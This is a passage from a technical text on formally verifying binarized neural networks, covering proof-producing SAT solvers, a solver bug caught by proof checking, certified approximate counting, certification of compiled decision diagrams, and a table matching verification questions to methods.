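An error in a compiler can make every later answer from the diagram wrong. Solvers have bugs too, and Yang and colleagues found one in their own. When a neuron's output is 0, their solver rewrites the neuron's constraint by negating all the literals. The solver failed to update the lists that determine which literals to count as true, so it sometimes drew false conclusions. They say the bug would have been hard to find with ordinary testing. They found it because they required the solver to produce proofs of its answers.

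If the solver finds an adversarial input, anyone can check it by running the network. If it reports that there is none, it has to output a step-by-step proof, and a separate program checks each step. Yang and colleagues extended the proof format with a step that derives a clause directly from a BNN constraint, which keeps the proofs short. The checker is formally verified down to its machine code.

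For 125 of the 960 questions, no adversarial input exists. With a limit of 500 seconds, the new solver proved this for all 125, and the checker confirmed 124 of the proofs. The best alternative had 77 proofs confirmed. Another solver, RoundingSat, answered 123 of the questions, but its checker could confirm only 67 of its proofs in time.

Approximate counts can have certificates too. The certificate records the solutions left after the random constraints, together with proofs that there are no others. Yang and colleagues certified 827 of the 960 counts, compared with 41 for the earlier CNF method. A certificate shows that the counter worked correctly, but the random constraints can still make the count inaccurate. With δ = 0.2, a certified count may be outside the tolerance up to 20% of the time.

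To certify a compiled diagram, we need a proof that it agrees with the network on every input in the region. To count with a d-DNNF, we also need the proof to establish that the circuit is decomposable and deterministic. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Randal Bryant and others on certified knowledge compilation, which uses this idea for formally verified model counting. The BNN compilers described in earlier sections don't produce such proofs.

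We could certify the diagram for the whole region using Shih's equivalence query, which looks for an input on which the diagram and the network disagree. Yang and colleagues' solver would have to prove that the region contains no such input, and the checker would have to confirm the proof. The query could be hard to answer for a large diagram, but we would have to answer it only once, so it would add to C and leave a unchanged.

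Some checks take less work and still catch some errors. We can compare the network and the diagram on random inputs from the region, although this will probably miss rare mistakes. We can also compile the network with two software packages. Under the same variable order, both must produce the same reduced OBDD. This would expose a bug in one of the packages, but not a mistake in the cardinality constraints we give to both.

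The table below suggests which method to try first. Its limits are approximate, since they come from experiments with different networks and computers.

| Question | Number of questions | Network and region | Method to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any question about a small region | any | up to about 100 million inputs in the region | run the network on every input |
| Does any input in the region get a wrong label? | one or a few per region | up to about 1,000 hidden neurons | SAT solver or integer programming |
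| Which feature values fix the label within the region? | hundreds of solver calls per explanation | hundreds of inputs, layers of about 50 neurons, radius 4 or 5 | compile the region |
| Exactly how many inputs in the region get each label? | one or more | hundreds of inputs, layers of about 50 neurons, radius 4 to 6 | compile the region |
| Roughly how many inputs have a given property? | one or a few | up to about 100 inputs and 400 hidden neurons, including questions about all possible inputs | approximate counting |
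| Explanations and exact probabilities over all possible inputs | many | fully connected networks with up to about 36 inputs, or convolutional networks with small filters | compile the whole network |
| Robustness answers that others must be able to check | one or a few per region | about 100 inputs and up to 400 hidden neurons | certified SAT solving or certified approximate counting |
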